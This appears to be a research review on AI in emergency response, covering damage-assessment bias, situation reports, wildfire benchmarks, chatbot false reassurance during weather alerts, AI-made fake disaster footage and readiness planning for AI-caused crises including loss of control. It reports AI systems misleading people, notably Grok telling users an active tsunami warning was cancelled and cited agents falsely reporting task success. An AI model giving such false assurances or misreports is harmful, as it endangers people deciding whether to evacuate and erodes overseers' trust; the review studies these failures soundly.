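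None of the usual safeguards worked well. Telling the models to rely only on the image cut the effect of naming the place and date from 14.5 points to 3.3, but it also reduced their detection of real damage by 21.3 points. Giving them the true share of damaged buildings still left an effect of 6.6 points. Leaving out the place name helps only partly, because models also guess where an image was taken. Among images of intact housing in similarly peaceful countries, open-weight models reported damage in 19.3% of those they wrongly placed in conflict-affected countries and 6.9% of those they placed in peaceful ones.

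The decisions were simulated, and no human analyst checked the answers. Many of the models also ran with little or no reasoning, and might do better with more. For now, an agency would be safer having a specialised damage detector and an analyst assess the damage, and using the general-purpose model to search or explain the results.

### Situation reports

Relief agencies rely on situation reports, which summarize what is known about deaths, shelter, water, blocked roads and other needs. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that wrote these reports from more than 1,100 documents about 13 humanitarian events. Five experienced humanitarian workers saw several strengths in it, but some of its citations were wrong. A wrong citation can waste more time than a missing one, because a reader may search the source for a figure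 that isn't there.

A report can also cover every topic and still lack the numbers people need. In *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, Kumar (2026) compared 261 AI reports with 121 human ones, using a checklist of 15 kinds of information found in professional reports. For Cyclone Idai, the best AI system scored 0.827 for completeness, about the same as the human benchmark of 0.821. But across the three main disasters, AI reports reproduced only 5.4–11.0% of the official figures from the same day.

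The other figures in the AI reports may have been correct but drawn from other sources, or the reports may have contained few numbers. But a planner ordering tents needs to know how many families have lost their homes, and a fluent paragraph about "urgent shelter needs" doesn't provide that number.

The usual automatic checks may not catch this problem. Kumar found that one common measure of text similarity tended to score more complete reports lower, and that a generic AI judge was inconsistent. The earlier humanitarian study concluded that well-guided AI judges could replace expert review because they agreed closely with people. Checking the key numbers against their sources would be safer, since it takes a person a few minutes and doesn't require judging style.

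### Wildfire records and staffing

*AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on wildfire work in October 2026 and studied six most closely, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model did five tasks, first with only the basic information and then with one addition, such as a database or details of similar fires.

Database access made the largest difference in a study that asked six models 156 questions about 2.3 million American fire records. Without the records, the models answered at most 16.0% correctly. When they could write and run their own database queries, they got at least 88.5% right, and the four proprietary models got 99.4–100%. Most of the two open-weight models' remaining errors came from guessing the wrong date format. The comparison mainly shows that models need the records to answer questions about them. But with scores this high, an official who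 can't write database queries could get a reliable answer in seconds, at least for questions as simple as these.

Predicting how many people a fire would need the next day was much harder. Zhao and colleagues divided each error by the fire's average staffing, so that large fires didn't dominate the result:

Error = (1/*n*) Σ |actual staff − predicted staff| / average staff on that fire

None of the six models predicted a fire's staffing more accurately than repeating today's number, which had an average error of 0.146 over 300 predictions. An error of 0.15 means a prediction was off by 30 for a fire that averaged 200 staff. The models' errors ranged from 0.157 to 0.193, and five of the six did worse when shown up to six similar past fires. The two open-weight models mostly applied the median change in those fires to today's staffing, a rule with an error of 0.249.

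Repeating today's number works because most days on a fire resemble the day before. But it can never predict that a fire is about to double in size, which is when a forecast would be most useful. A model that predicted such jumps but was slightly off on ordinary days could be more valuable despite a worse average error. The results don't show whether any of these models can predict jumps. They also include no human experts, and an experienced commander might not beat the simple rule either.

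For fire danger, a small model trained for the task scored 0.851 out of 1, while the best of the six general models scored 0.697 with the original prompts. Rewording the prompt in two ways changed the order of the models and lowered one model's score by 0.136. The wording of the test prompt could therefore affect which model a fire agency chooses from such a ranking.

The models also lacked information that a local forecaster would have. Two of them predicted a fire in only 4% and 6% of cases, although 34% of the test cases had one. Once the researchers gave them the true rate, the two models predicted fires in 25% and 17% of cases.

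An earlier smoke-free picture helped all six models find smoke they had missed in camera images, but four of them also raised more false alarms. Part of the gain came from the test's design, because more time separated the two pictures when the later one showed smoke. After the researchers removed this timing clue, the earlier picture still helped the models find somewhat more smoke.

Zhao and colleagues gave the models no worked examples and didn't turn on extra reasoning, so better instructions might improve the scores. Even so, the results suggest that buyers should compare an AI adviser with the simplest method available before comparing it with other AI models.

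### Why a better model may not make a better team

In most emergency services a person still makes the final decision, so the accuracy of the model alone can be misleading. Suppose a dispatcher has two options and the model recommends one:

Team accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *c*

Here *a* is the share of the model's advice that is right, *r* is the share of right advice that the dispatcher accepts, and *c* is the share of wrong advice that the dispatcher catches. If the model is right 80% of the time, and the dispatcher accepts 95% of its right advice and catches 70% of its wrong advice, the team is right 90% of the time. Suppose a new model is right 88% of the time, but the dispatcher trusts it more, accepting 98% of its right advice and catching only 5% of its wrong advice. The team is then right only 87% of the time.

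This kind of trust is called over-reliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines as relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The paper used AI models to look for over-reliance in 1,339 reported AI incidents. Incident reports can show that over-reliance happens, but not how often, because nobody reports the many times when someone failed to check the AI and it happened to be right.

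The two dispatch trials point to the opposite problem. If dispatchers had followed the advice more, they would have recognised more cardiac arrests in Copenhagen and chosen the sicker patient more often in Sweden. Training people to trust a tool may help when they ignore good advice, but it is dangerous when they already accept bad advice. An emergency service needs to measure *r* and *c* separately, because a single figure for how often staff follow the tool can't show which problem the service has.

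SAPEA warns that giving machines more tasks can also disrupt coordination and weaken people's situational awareness, their understanding of what is happening around them and what may happen next. For example, an analyst who looks through drone images for damaged houses may also notice a broken bridge, but one who receives only a list of damage ratings won't. If the software then fails, the second analyst has to take over a situation they haven't been following.

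SAPEA notes that the EU's AI Act treats systems for dispatching emergency services or setting their priorities as high-risk. It interprets the Act as ruling out fully autonomous use of these systems. But human approval is a safeguard only if the person can understand and question the system's advice. For example, a dispatcher who can't read Nepali can approve a translation without being able to judge it.

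### What has changed since the SAPEA review

SAPEA's December 2025 review cautioned that damage assessment with language models still needed testing. The place-name study has since supported that caution by finding a serious fault in much newer models. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol's false-alarm rate rose by 12.1 points when the request named the place. Larger models may not fix this, because the effect grew with model size within three model families.

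SAPEA also warned that AI does poorly in new situations without training data. Chen and colleagues found that models reported damage that did not exist because their training data contained too much about an earlier disaster. An agency therefore needs to test a damage-assessment tool on both famous and unfamiliar disaster sites.

Newer models most clearly deserve more trust for looking up facts, provided they can query the records. But better accuracy doesn't answer SAPEA's objection to using AI for moral trade-offs, such as which of two villages should wait for rescue, because SAPEA questions whether AI has a mandate to make or support such high-impact decisions.

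SAPEA found no evidence on how much human control different crisis tasks need. Exercises could provide some. Organisers could give half the teams an AI damage map that wrongly marks several intact streets as destroyed, then time how long each team takes to send rescuers to the right place. Halfway through, they could switch the map off and see which teams still know where their rescuers are.

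## AI assistants, fabricated content and how the public responds

An emergency service can test a dispatch tool before buying it, but it can't choose which chatbot residents ask about a flood or which videos turn up in their feeds. Chatbot answers and videos can both change what the public does. To judge how much, it helps to separate exposure (someone sees a false claim), belief (they accept it) and action (they do something different because of it, such as staying at home). Researchers have often documented exposure to falsehoods made by AI, but they have measured action mainly for falsehoods that people invented and spread themselves.

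### Epistemic security

In *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) argue that a democratic society can act together in time only if its members have access to reliable information. They define epistemic security partly by how well people assess information, so a country full of rumours could still be fairly secure if its people knew which sources to trust.

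*Exploring epistemic security* (Seger et al., 2022) explains why this matters in a crisis. People who receive conflicting information tend to reach conflicting conclusions, which makes it hard to coordinate them. When time is short, they also rely on shortcuts, such as whether many others seem to believe a claim, and automated accounts can fake that agreement. The paper lists both "adversaries and blunderers" as threats, so the harm need not be deliberate. A chatbot that passes on an outdated tsunami bulletin is an example of the second.

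False information can also create an emergency where there was none. After two men shouted at each other on an underground platform at Oxford Circus in London in 2017, false reports of gunshots spread on Twitter and a crowd of Christmas shoppers stampeded. Nobody had planned it, and AI had no reported role.

Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?*, argues that the level of epistemic security a society needs is rising. If new risks require faster or wider cooperation, a society can fall below that level even if its information stays equally reliable. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has a unit for measuring how much epistemic security a society has or needs. The nearest evidence is indirect, such as the link between trust and lower COVID-19 infection rates, which could have other causes.

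### What invented crises can show

In September 2025 the British think tank Demos and the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, brought together 30 experts from industry, academia and government. *Why Crisis Resilience Depends on Epistemic Security* (Seger, 2026) describes the four crises they invented. In one, deepfakes are used to blame a minority for a far-right chemical attack. In another, corrupted digital records undermine the courts. The third is a bank run, and in the fourth a foreign power exploits its control of digital infrastructure.

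The experts then mapped how citizens, platforms, governments and hostile groups would influence one another, and looked for places to intervene. In the bank run scenario, hostile states spend months spreading exaggerated stories about British banks. Small but real thefts from accounts then come to light, and people take them as evidence of a cover-up. Deepfakes of trusted financial figures add to the panic, customers rush to withdraw their money, and banking apps fail under the load. When one bank needs emergency support from the Treasury, the public treats the support as proof of collapse.

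Scenario work is good at finding steps like that last one. A finance ministry might plan the rescue carefully without considering that announcing it could make the run worse. There is some precedent in the case of Metro Bank, whose customers withdrew money in 2019 after false rumours about the bank spread on WhatsApp, although it was solvent.

Scenarios can't show how likely a crisis is. If the bank run needs six steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 12% chance (0.7⁶) once the first conditions are in place. Adding detail to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. Seger says that similar exercises anticipated communication failures during COVID-19 and events like the riots in Southport, England, in 2024. To judge how well such exercises predict events, someone would also have to count the scenarios that didn't come true.

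*Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026), the resulting study, identifies seven areas for action, including local news, media literacy, cybersecurity and crisis protocols for online platforms. All seven came up in all four scenarios, but some of this agreement was to be expected because the organisers had set out to study failures of information. The agreement also doesn't show which areas a government should choose if it can fund only two.

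### A test of false reassurance

Kadharmoideen Fadurudeen, an independent researcher, happened to be trying out a weather assistant in Tucson, Arizona, during a real flash flood warning. A version that couldn't see official alerts stated that there were none, when the National Weather Service had issued two. This is false reassurance, which means telling someone that there is no alert or hazard while an official alert is active. The incident led to one of the most direct tests of an AI assistant during official alerts.

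*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how often LLMs give false reassurance about severe weather. A program recorded official alerts and weather conditions in October 2026, and Fadurudeen saved them as 117 cases that could be replayed later. An alert was active in 69 cases. Another 32 were for places in the United States without an alert, and 16 were for places abroad that the US weather service doesn't cover.

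The assistant, Stormwise, normally looks up the alerts for a place and passes their headlines to Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model returns advice and a severity rating. Fadurudeen ran the same cases through versions that differed in whether the model received the alerts and in how its instructions were worded. A neutral wording of the instructions left out Stormwise's guidance on what to do when there are no alerts. In one version without alerts, the instructions also required the model to disclose that it couldn't see them and to point users to official sources.

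| Version | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm on a quiet day | Alarm rated moderate or higher on a quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts, Stormwise's usual instructions | 0% (0 of 66) | 0% | 0% |
| Alerts, neutral instructions | 0% (0 of 69) | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 37.7% (26 of 69) | 96.9% | 46.9% |
| No alerts, told to disclose this | 44.9% (31 of 69) | 100% | 46.9% |

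In this test, the model gave no false reassurance when it had access to the alerts. Without access, it never repeated the flat denial from Tucson, but it often described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. Users may find this harder to catch than a flat denial, because an answer about pleasant weather contains no claim about alerts that they could check.

Telling the model to disclose its limitation didn't help. Only 12 of the 69 answers in that version were classed as disclosing it, while 31 still reassured the user. The share of reassuring answers rose from 37.7% to 44.9%, but this could easily be chance, since 14 cases changed to reassurance and 9 changed away from it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, an earlier study that Fadurudeen cites, an instruction to be open about failures cut AI agents' false reports of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. The instruction may have worked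 less well for the weather model because it received no error message, only an absence of alerts, whereas those agents' tools had visibly failed.

The alarms on quiet days had a different cause. When the model had access to official alerts but was given neutral instructions, it assigned a severity above "none" to 28 of the 32 quiet places (87.5%), though it rated 27 of those 28 as "minor". Adding one sentence, which told it to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency, cut the share to 31.3%. Removing that sentence from Stormwise's full instructions raised the share only from 0% to 3.1%, so something else in them was also preventing alarms. A developer who connects an assistant to official alerts therefore still has to test it on days without any.

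The study is small and has several weaknesses. Fadurudeen built Stormwise, entered it in a competition with prize money, and labelled all the answers alone. In a first pass, 6 of the 66 answers from the usual version (9.1%) counted as false reassurance. Fadurudeen then wrote more detailed categories, and none of the six counted any longer, because each had either named the hazard but played it down or dealt with it correctly. But playing down a flood warning may also lead someone to delay leaving. If answers that played down the alert also count as failures, the rates for the four versions become 4.5%, 1.4%, 47.8% and 49.3%. The gap between versions with and without alerts is still large, but the usual version no longer has a failure rate of zero.

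The 69 alert cases came from only 59 separate events, and none had the weather service's highest severity rating. Tornado and hurricane alerts were almost entirely missing. The recording computer was also asleep for 77% of the period, so it probably missed many short warnings, which leave the least time to correct a mistake. If the true error rate were 1%, there would still be a 52% chance of seeing no errors in 66 answers (0.99⁶⁶), but 10,000 people would be misled if a million asked during a storm.

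The 37.7% figure also doesn't describe chatbots in general. Many can search the web, and when Fadurudeen gave the model a plain question without special instructions, its reply in all 69 alert cases was a question about what the user wanted to prepare for. These replies gave no false reassurance, but they wouldn't be much help in a flash flood.

Some of the most useful findings are about testing. In an automatic text search, the disclosure instruction appeared to cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%, but the search caught only 4 of the 57 cases Fadurudeen found by reading the answers from both versions. Ten supposed tsunami warnings in an early set of cases turned out to be test messages, and Stormwise had no filter to stop it from presenting such messages to users as real. The usual version also failed to answer in three alert cases, apparently because complicated alerts used up the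 space allowed for its answer.

### Grok and the Pacific tsunami

A widely used chatbot had already denied the danger in a real emergency. On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast set off tsunami alerts around the ocean. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025) reports that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center issued its warning for Hawaii at 2:43 pm and kept it active until after 10:30 pm. Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X, repeatedly told users that the center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm and that Hawaii was safe. The waves arrived that evening, so anyone who believed Grok would have thought the danger was over before they came.

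Four minutes after making this claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way. Two neighbours asking minutes apart could therefore have received opposite advice. For the same reason, a single test question is a poor check on a chatbot in a fast-moving emergency.

Some users reported similar errors in the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results. One critic had added "+ai" to a search to make a summary appear, so that example may not show what most people saw. Google said its search results update quickly, and it later showed a dedicated alert to people searching about the tsunami.

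The tsunami caused no major damage in the places the false answers concerned. This is weak evidence of how dangerous the error was, since the same false answers would have been online if the wave had been larger. It isn't known how many people in Hawaii read them, and there is no published evidence that anyone stayed near the shore because of them.

Grok made other mistakes in 2025. After the mass shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney, it misidentified a man who had saved lives and falsely claimed that a victim had staged his injuries, according to AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025). *Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) describes how Grok mistook old footage from an airport in Sudan for an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase while the two countries were fighting. Stockwell, a researcher at CETaS, explains that a chatbot asked about a live event must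 rely on what is already online, including viral posts. It is therefore most likely to repeat rumours in the first hours, when people most want answers and reporters have confirmed least.

These are examples that somebody noticed, so they can't show how often chatbots get emergencies wrong. Most of them concern one product, whose public replies on X are easier to check than private conversations with other assistants. Newer versions may do better. A regulator could measure how often the main assistants err by asking them the same questions every few minutes during real alerts and comparing the answers with the official record, much as Fadurudeen did with one model afterwards.

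### Fabricated images and video

Fake footage of the same tsunami reached far more people than Grok's answers are known to have reached. Elmas (2025), in *PNG social media account sharing fake tsunami footage made with AI*, traced one compilation, viewed more than 11 million times, to clips made with AI. Some of the deception required no new AI content, because people put new captions on existing videos. In another check, Elmas found real footage of earlier disasters with false captions. Full Fact's *Footage showing tsunami engulfing Russian towns is AI-generated* (2025) examined a compilation of ten clips, at least four of which had circulated before the earthquake.

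Stockwell counts at least 15 crises in which AI has helped spread confusion, conspiracy theories or calls to violence. Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises* gives the period as July 2024 to December 2025. The count shows that fabricated content is now common in major crises, but not how much difference the content made or how many comparable crises had none.

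The Southport riots show how hard that is to work out. After the murder of three girls in July 2024, the authorities were slow to release facts about the suspect. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that this "created a vacuum where misinformation was able to grow". According to Stockwell, the false information about the suspect first appeared on Channel3Now, a website that used AI to assemble news stories with little human oversight. People also made AI-generated songs and images that encouraged attacks on Muslims and migrants. Extremist groups used the rumours to organise protests, and rioters attacked migrants and injured police officers.

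False information clearly preceded harmful action in this case, but how much AI contributed is unknown. A person could have started the same rumour, and people repeated it and organised the protests. Removing the songs and images might have made very little difference compared with an earlier official statement.

AI can also distort real evidence, even when the person using it means well. After the shooting of the activist Charlie Kirk in the United States in 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of the suspect, and amateur investigators used AI tools to sharpen them. The tools filled in details that the originals didn't contain, and some of the results changed the suspect's face or shirt, which could lead people to accuse the wrong man.

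Fabricated content may also weaken belief in true warnings. Beaty (2025), in *AI misinformation is threatening emergency communications. Here's how to fix that*, applies what legal scholars call the liar's dividend, in which people who know that convincing fakes exist can dismiss real evidence as fake. Someone who has seen ten fake tsunamis might hesitate over a genuine alert. This would do harm even if nobody believed the fakes. Evidence on a similar effect, that of false alarms on later behaviour, is mixed, and Beaty cites no measurement of the liar's dividend in an emergency.

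### Falsehoods that people wrote

Most viral falsehoods about disasters can be made without AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Extreme Weather* (2025) studied 300 of the most-liked false or misleading posts about extreme weather from April 2023 to April 2025, with 100 from X, 100 from YouTube and 100 from Meta's two main platforms. The posts came from campaigners and organisations known for denying climate change. Some claimed that the government had steered hurricanes with weather weapons or that officials had refused aid to hurricane victims. The researchers used AI to help find such posts, but they weren't studying AI-generated content.

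The researchers started from accounts already known for climate denial and selected false posts, which had 221 million views. Only 1% of the posts on X and 2% of those on Meta's platforms carried a correction. None of the YouTube videos did, although 59 had a general information panel. These figures are useful evidence about moderation, but because of how the posts were selected, they can't be used to estimate what share of all posts about a disaster were false.

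The center also compared the reach of Alex Jones, an American conspiracy theorist, with that of emergency organisations and news outlets during the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. On X, 44 of his misleading posts had 408 million views, compared with 33 million for relevant posts by ten emergency organisations and 148 million for those by ten large news outlets. Jones's total is nearly twice that of the 300 posts in the main sample. Many of his most-viewed posts must therefore have fallen outside that sample, which was meant to contain the most-liked posts, but the center doesn't explain why.

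View counts on X are also a weak measure of what people in Los Angeles knew. Most of Jones's audience was presumably elsewhere, and residents could get evacuation orders from phone alerts, television or a police officer at the door. The comparison shows that a popular liar can reach more people on one platform than the fire service can, but not that residents ignored the fire service.

Some people acted on such falsehoods. A man was arrested after threatening FEMA staff near a relief site following Hurricane Helene. After the Texas floods of July 2025, conspiracy theorists blamed a company that seeds clouds to produce rain. *Extreme weather misinformation 'putting lives at risk,' study warns* (The Star, 2025) reports that the company received more than 100 death threats, according to the center, and that its chief executive confirmed several to AFP. A man also disabled a weather radar in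 Oklahoma City. Such an attack reduces a city's ability to detect the next storm, whether a person or an AI wrote the rumour behind it.

### From exposure to action

The harm from a false claim depends on how many people see it while they are in danger, how many of those believe it and how many of the believers then act differently:

People who act differently = people exposed × share in danger who see it in time × share who believe it × share of believers who act on it

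The invented figures below compare a fake tsunami video with a chatbot's false all-clear.

| | Fake video | False answer from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 4,000,000 | 2,000 |
| In danger and see it in time | 10,000 (0.25%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| Believe it | 2,000 (20%) | 800 (50%) |
| Act differently | 100 (5%) | 200 (25%) |

The chatbot reaches very few people but affects twice as many decisions, because the people asking it are in danger and about to decide what to do. The direction of the error also matters. A video that exaggerates a wave might make people leave unnecessarily and block the roads, while a false all-clear might make them stay. Real figures for the last two rows would resolve much of the uncertainty, but hardly any exist for AI falsehoods in emergencies.

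Researchers have come closest to measuring the whole chain in a case that didn't involve AI. On 5 September 2017, as Hurricane Irma approached Florida, the radio host Rush Limbaugh told listeners that officials and the media were using hurricanes to create panic about climate change. *Political Storms* (Long, Chen and Rohla, 2020) used smartphone locations to see who left home, and precinct election results to infer how each phone's owner had probably voted. About 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters.

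The broadcast and the news coverage of it probably contributed. UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded 'Hurricane Skepticism,' Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate* (2020) reports that the two groups had left at about the same rate in the two days before the broadcast, and that the daily gap between them was widest on 6 and 7 September. There had been no such gap before earlier hurricanes. The gap remained when Long and colleagues compared people living within 150 metres of each other, who faced nearly the same danger.

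The study can't show how many lives were at risk, because it used hurricane watches and warnings instead of local evacuation orders. Some of the people who stayed may have been right to stay. Limbaugh also had a large audience that had trusted him for years, which an anonymous AI video doesn't have. A chatbot that someone consults every day might come closer to having that trust.

Elsewhere, the evidence on how misinformation affects people's actions is weaker than the conclusions drawn from it. *The Impact of Misinformation on Social Media* (Hilberts, Govers et al., 2025) reviewed research on misinformation in natural disasters. Of 173 studies, 9 met its criteria, and 8 of those analysed Twitter. The review concludes that misinformation prompted inappropriate actions and overwhelmed emergency services. That may be true, but tweets mostly show what people posted rather than what they did,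 and only one of the nine studies used a survey as its main method. The search took place in April 2024, before most of the AI cases described here.

Cases published in 2026 provide stronger signs of harm, though not from AI. The *World Disasters Report 2026*, released in March by the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC, 2026), describes rumours in South Sudan that aid agencies were handing out poisoned food. People avoided the aid, and threats against local Red Cross staff temporarily disrupted operations. After the floods in Valencia, people attacked Red Cross volunteers following false claims that the organisation was diverting aid to migrants. In June, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Conflict and crisis hub*, conspiracy networks blamed an American research programme for earthquakes in Venezuela and heatwaves in Europe, which shows that people can reuse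 an old theory for a new disaster without much help from technology.

Responders therefore lose time to false information, but nobody seems to have measured how much of that time is lost because of AI. Emergency services could log the hours they spend checking and answering each rumour, and whether AI produced it. To measure the effect on the public, researchers could repeat the smartphone study after a chatbot gives a false all-clear, comparing places where many people use it with similar places where few do. There is good evidence that people see AI falsehoods in emergencies, but little on whether they believe them and almost none on whether they act on them.

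### How AI could help people respond

An AI assistant should be judged against what people know without it, which is often not much. *Awareness and Action* (2025) checked survey answers about Hurricane Ian, which struck Florida in 2022, against a database of evacuation orders. Of the respondents who were under an order, 44% didn't know it.

Suppose 20,000 people under such an order ask an assistant that gets the order right 95% of the time. If 44% of them were unaware, 8,360 people would learn that they should leave, while 560 who already knew would receive a false all-clear. Even a fallible assistant could then do more good than harm. People who ask may be better informed than average, though, which would reduce the benefit. The errors could also come all at once, because a chatbot that is accurate the rest of the year may pick up one false bulletin on the day of a flood and give nearly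 everyone the wrong answer.

This makes a good case for official chatbots, or for commercial ones connected directly to official alerts. Stormwise's usual version avoided both outright false reassurance and false alarms in Fadurudeen's test, which is encouraging for a system built by one person. But Fadurudeen didn't score whether the advice was correct, and no users took part. Knowing about an evacuation order is also only one part of deciding whether to leave. In a survey of 2,557 people on the US Gulf Coast, *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* found that people's own sense of the danger from wind and storm surge predicted evacuation, as did living in a mobile home and relying on the media or family for the decision. An assistant that explains how high the water could rise at someone's address might therefore influence that decision more than one that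 only repeats the order.

AI can also help officials notice rumours. After the Southport riots, researchers used SMART, a tool that sorts social media posts automatically, to show how quickly false claims had spread and where in the UK they were concentrated. This is useful for learning afterwards, but to raise response capacity during a crisis, a tool like this has to find the rumour early enough for someone to answer it. Stockwell doesn't report that the police or the government did so.

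Corrections reach more people when they come early, because attention fades quickly. Beaty cites research finding that engagement with viral posts can have a half-life of under two hours. If engagement halves every two hours, the share still to come after *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/2). A correction attached after one hour would be in place for 71% of the engagement, one after six hours for 12.5%, and one after twelve hours for less than 2%. A fact-check published the next morning can still be valuable to historians and journalists, but it comes too late for people who were deciding whether to evacuate.

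The content of a correction also matters. *A toolbox to deal with misinformation in disaster risk management* (Vicari, Komendatova and colleagues, 2025) summarises a South Korean study of rumours about radiation in food, which found that refuting a rumour with facts and evidence worked better than simply denying it or attacking its source. The paper also cites research showing that verified government accounts helped to debunk a rumour during Hurricanes Harvey and Irma that shelters were checking immigration status. According to a review by Hilberts and colleagues, 71% of the 2,032 unique tweets studied from Harvey debunked the rumour, compared with 43% of the 601 from Irma. These figures do not measure whether people who feared the checks went to the shelters.

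AI can also produce corrections. In a trial Stockwell describes, about 2,000 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with a model called DebunkBot. Their confidence in the theory fell by 20%, and some of the reductions lasted two months. The trial measured belief directly, which most studies of AI falsehoods don't do. But DebunkBot could draw on a large body of knowledge about established theories. In the first hour after an attack, nobody may know who did it, and a persuasive chatbot with the wrong facts would make matters worse.

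Some remedies avoid that problem because they don't require anyone to establish the truth in time. Beaty suggests showing people typical fakes before hurricane season, attaching digital signatures to official images, and stopping payments for fast-spreading unverified posts during an emergency. The European Union's Digital Services Act already allows for large platforms to take special measures in a crisis, such as giving official information more prominence. These measures seem sensible, but they could slow a resident's true report that a bridge has collapsed. Posts like that have helped responders find stranded people and map damage.

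Someone also has to decide when such measures begin. CETaS has called on the British government to prepare a crisis response strategy specifically for AI (Horton, 2026, *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*). The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that no single institution in the UK is responsible for keeping reliable information visible in a crisis. If a chatbot told people that a flood warning still in force had been cancelled, the weather service, the media regulator and the company that runs the chatbot could each reasonably assume that correcting the error was somebody else's job.

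## Measuring readiness for emergencies caused by AI

When AI causes the emergency, it may again be unclear whose job it is to respond. Governments have handled few such emergencies, so researchers have few responses to measure and have instead developed ways to judge readiness. They have collected indicators of how well a society could withstand harm from AI, identified the capabilities governments would need, and rated what 24 countries already have in place.

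### Indicators for a whole society

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) is based on the premise that the harm an AI model does depends partly on where people use it. Developers test models before release, but the same model might do much more damage in a country that is slow to update its software than in one that updates it quickly. The framework sorts indicators of such conditions into three groups.

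- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poor public health or heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and teams that handle cyberattacks.
- **Adaptive capacity** covers policies that reduce the danger over years, such as training more cybersecurity staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

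The prototype covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI system. Institutions know less about this kind of emergency than any other, but the prototype omits it because Gandhi and colleagues decided that researchers hadn't yet defined it well enough to choose indicators.

They applied the framework to Australia, using public data. Some results show that a country can rank highly despite gaps in its safeguards. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, puts Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required cybersecurity practices in 2024. The GHS Index ranks Australia second in the world for its oversight of risky biological research, with a score of 50%, even though Australia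 doesn't require DNA suppliers to screen orders before sale.

Other indicators only loosely matched what they were meant to measure. Gandhi and colleagues used Australia's 1.8 million developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, to represent the number of cybersecurity professionals, though most of those developers presumably do other work. For the national plan for chemical and biological incidents, they entered "CLAUDE grades B-" against a NATO standard. This apparently refers to the AI model, but they don't explain how it arrived at the grade. The GHS Index's score of 100% for risk communication appears under both coping and adaptive capacity, so a total would have counted it twice.

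Gandhi and colleagues did not calculate a total. They had no baseline, because they had not defined how much resilience is enough or collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which can show that Australia is 15th in the world for its medical supply chain, but not whether its stockpiles would last through an attack. Instead, they named areas for improvement, which a minister can use without knowing Australia's rank. These were stockpiles, screening and training for chemical and biological threats, the government's own cybersecurity, and the cyber workforce.

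They also suggest that AI developers could use such assessments to decide on safeguards. If a country resists cyberattacks well, a developer might give less priority to safeguards against a model's hacking abilities there. This is risky for threats that cross borders, because someone in a well-defended country could use the model to attack a hospital in a poorly defended one.

### Which capabilities many scenarios need

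Governments usually prepare for the risks they rank highest by likelihood and impact, but forecasts about AI differ too widely for this to work well. The planning method that Mengesha and colleagues published in August 2026 uses scenarios instead. For each scenario, officials work out who would detect it, which agency would take charge and what legal powers that agency would need. They can do this without knowing how likely the scenario is. Repeating the exercise for many different scenarios shows which capabilities are needed repeatedly.

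The choice of scenarios matters. The US government once derived its list of needed capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios, and the list was skewed because 12 of them involved terrorism. To avoid a similar skew, Mengesha and colleagues chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-aided biological threats and AI-aided cyberattacks. For each class they picked three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They ended up with 28 scenarios by one count in the paper and 29 by another.

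They define a capability as an action applied to a target, such as containing (the action) computing power (the target), and list 65. Raters judge each capability in each scenario with three yes-or-no gates and two three-point scales.

- **Applicable (A):** the scenario creates a need for the capability. If it doesn't, the raters leave the rest blank.
- **Deployable (D):** a reasonably competent government could improvise it in time, without specific preparation.
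- **Necessary (N):** nothing else could realistically replace it, so the response would fail without it.
- **Effectiveness (E):** from 1, no better than doing nothing, to 3, enough to change the course of the crisis.
- **Externalities (X):** from 1, which means only money and effort, to 3, which means harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were in little danger.

Each scenario also has a severity (S) from 1 for a national crisis to 3 for a threat to humanity's existence.

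Timing affects these ratings, so the raters divide each scenario into stages. They look for the earliest stage at which action is needed, a government acting in good faith would know this and agree to act, and the action could still reach its target. This is more realistic than assuming that governments act at once, but it still assumes they act as soon as they have good reason to. The UK's delays in 2020 suggest that many would take longer.

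The ratings don't produce an overall score. A government chooses a rule that reflects its priorities, and counts the scenarios in which each capability passes. The "no-regret" rule looks for capabilities that help in many situations at a tolerable cost:

No-regret count = number of scenarios in which A = 1, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2

The invented ratings below apply it to two capabilities and three scenarios.

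| Scenario | Coordinating agencies | Cutting off computing power |
|---|---|---|
| AI-aided attack on a power grid (S = 1) | A = 1, E = 2, X = 1: passes | A = 1, E = 1, X = 3: fails |
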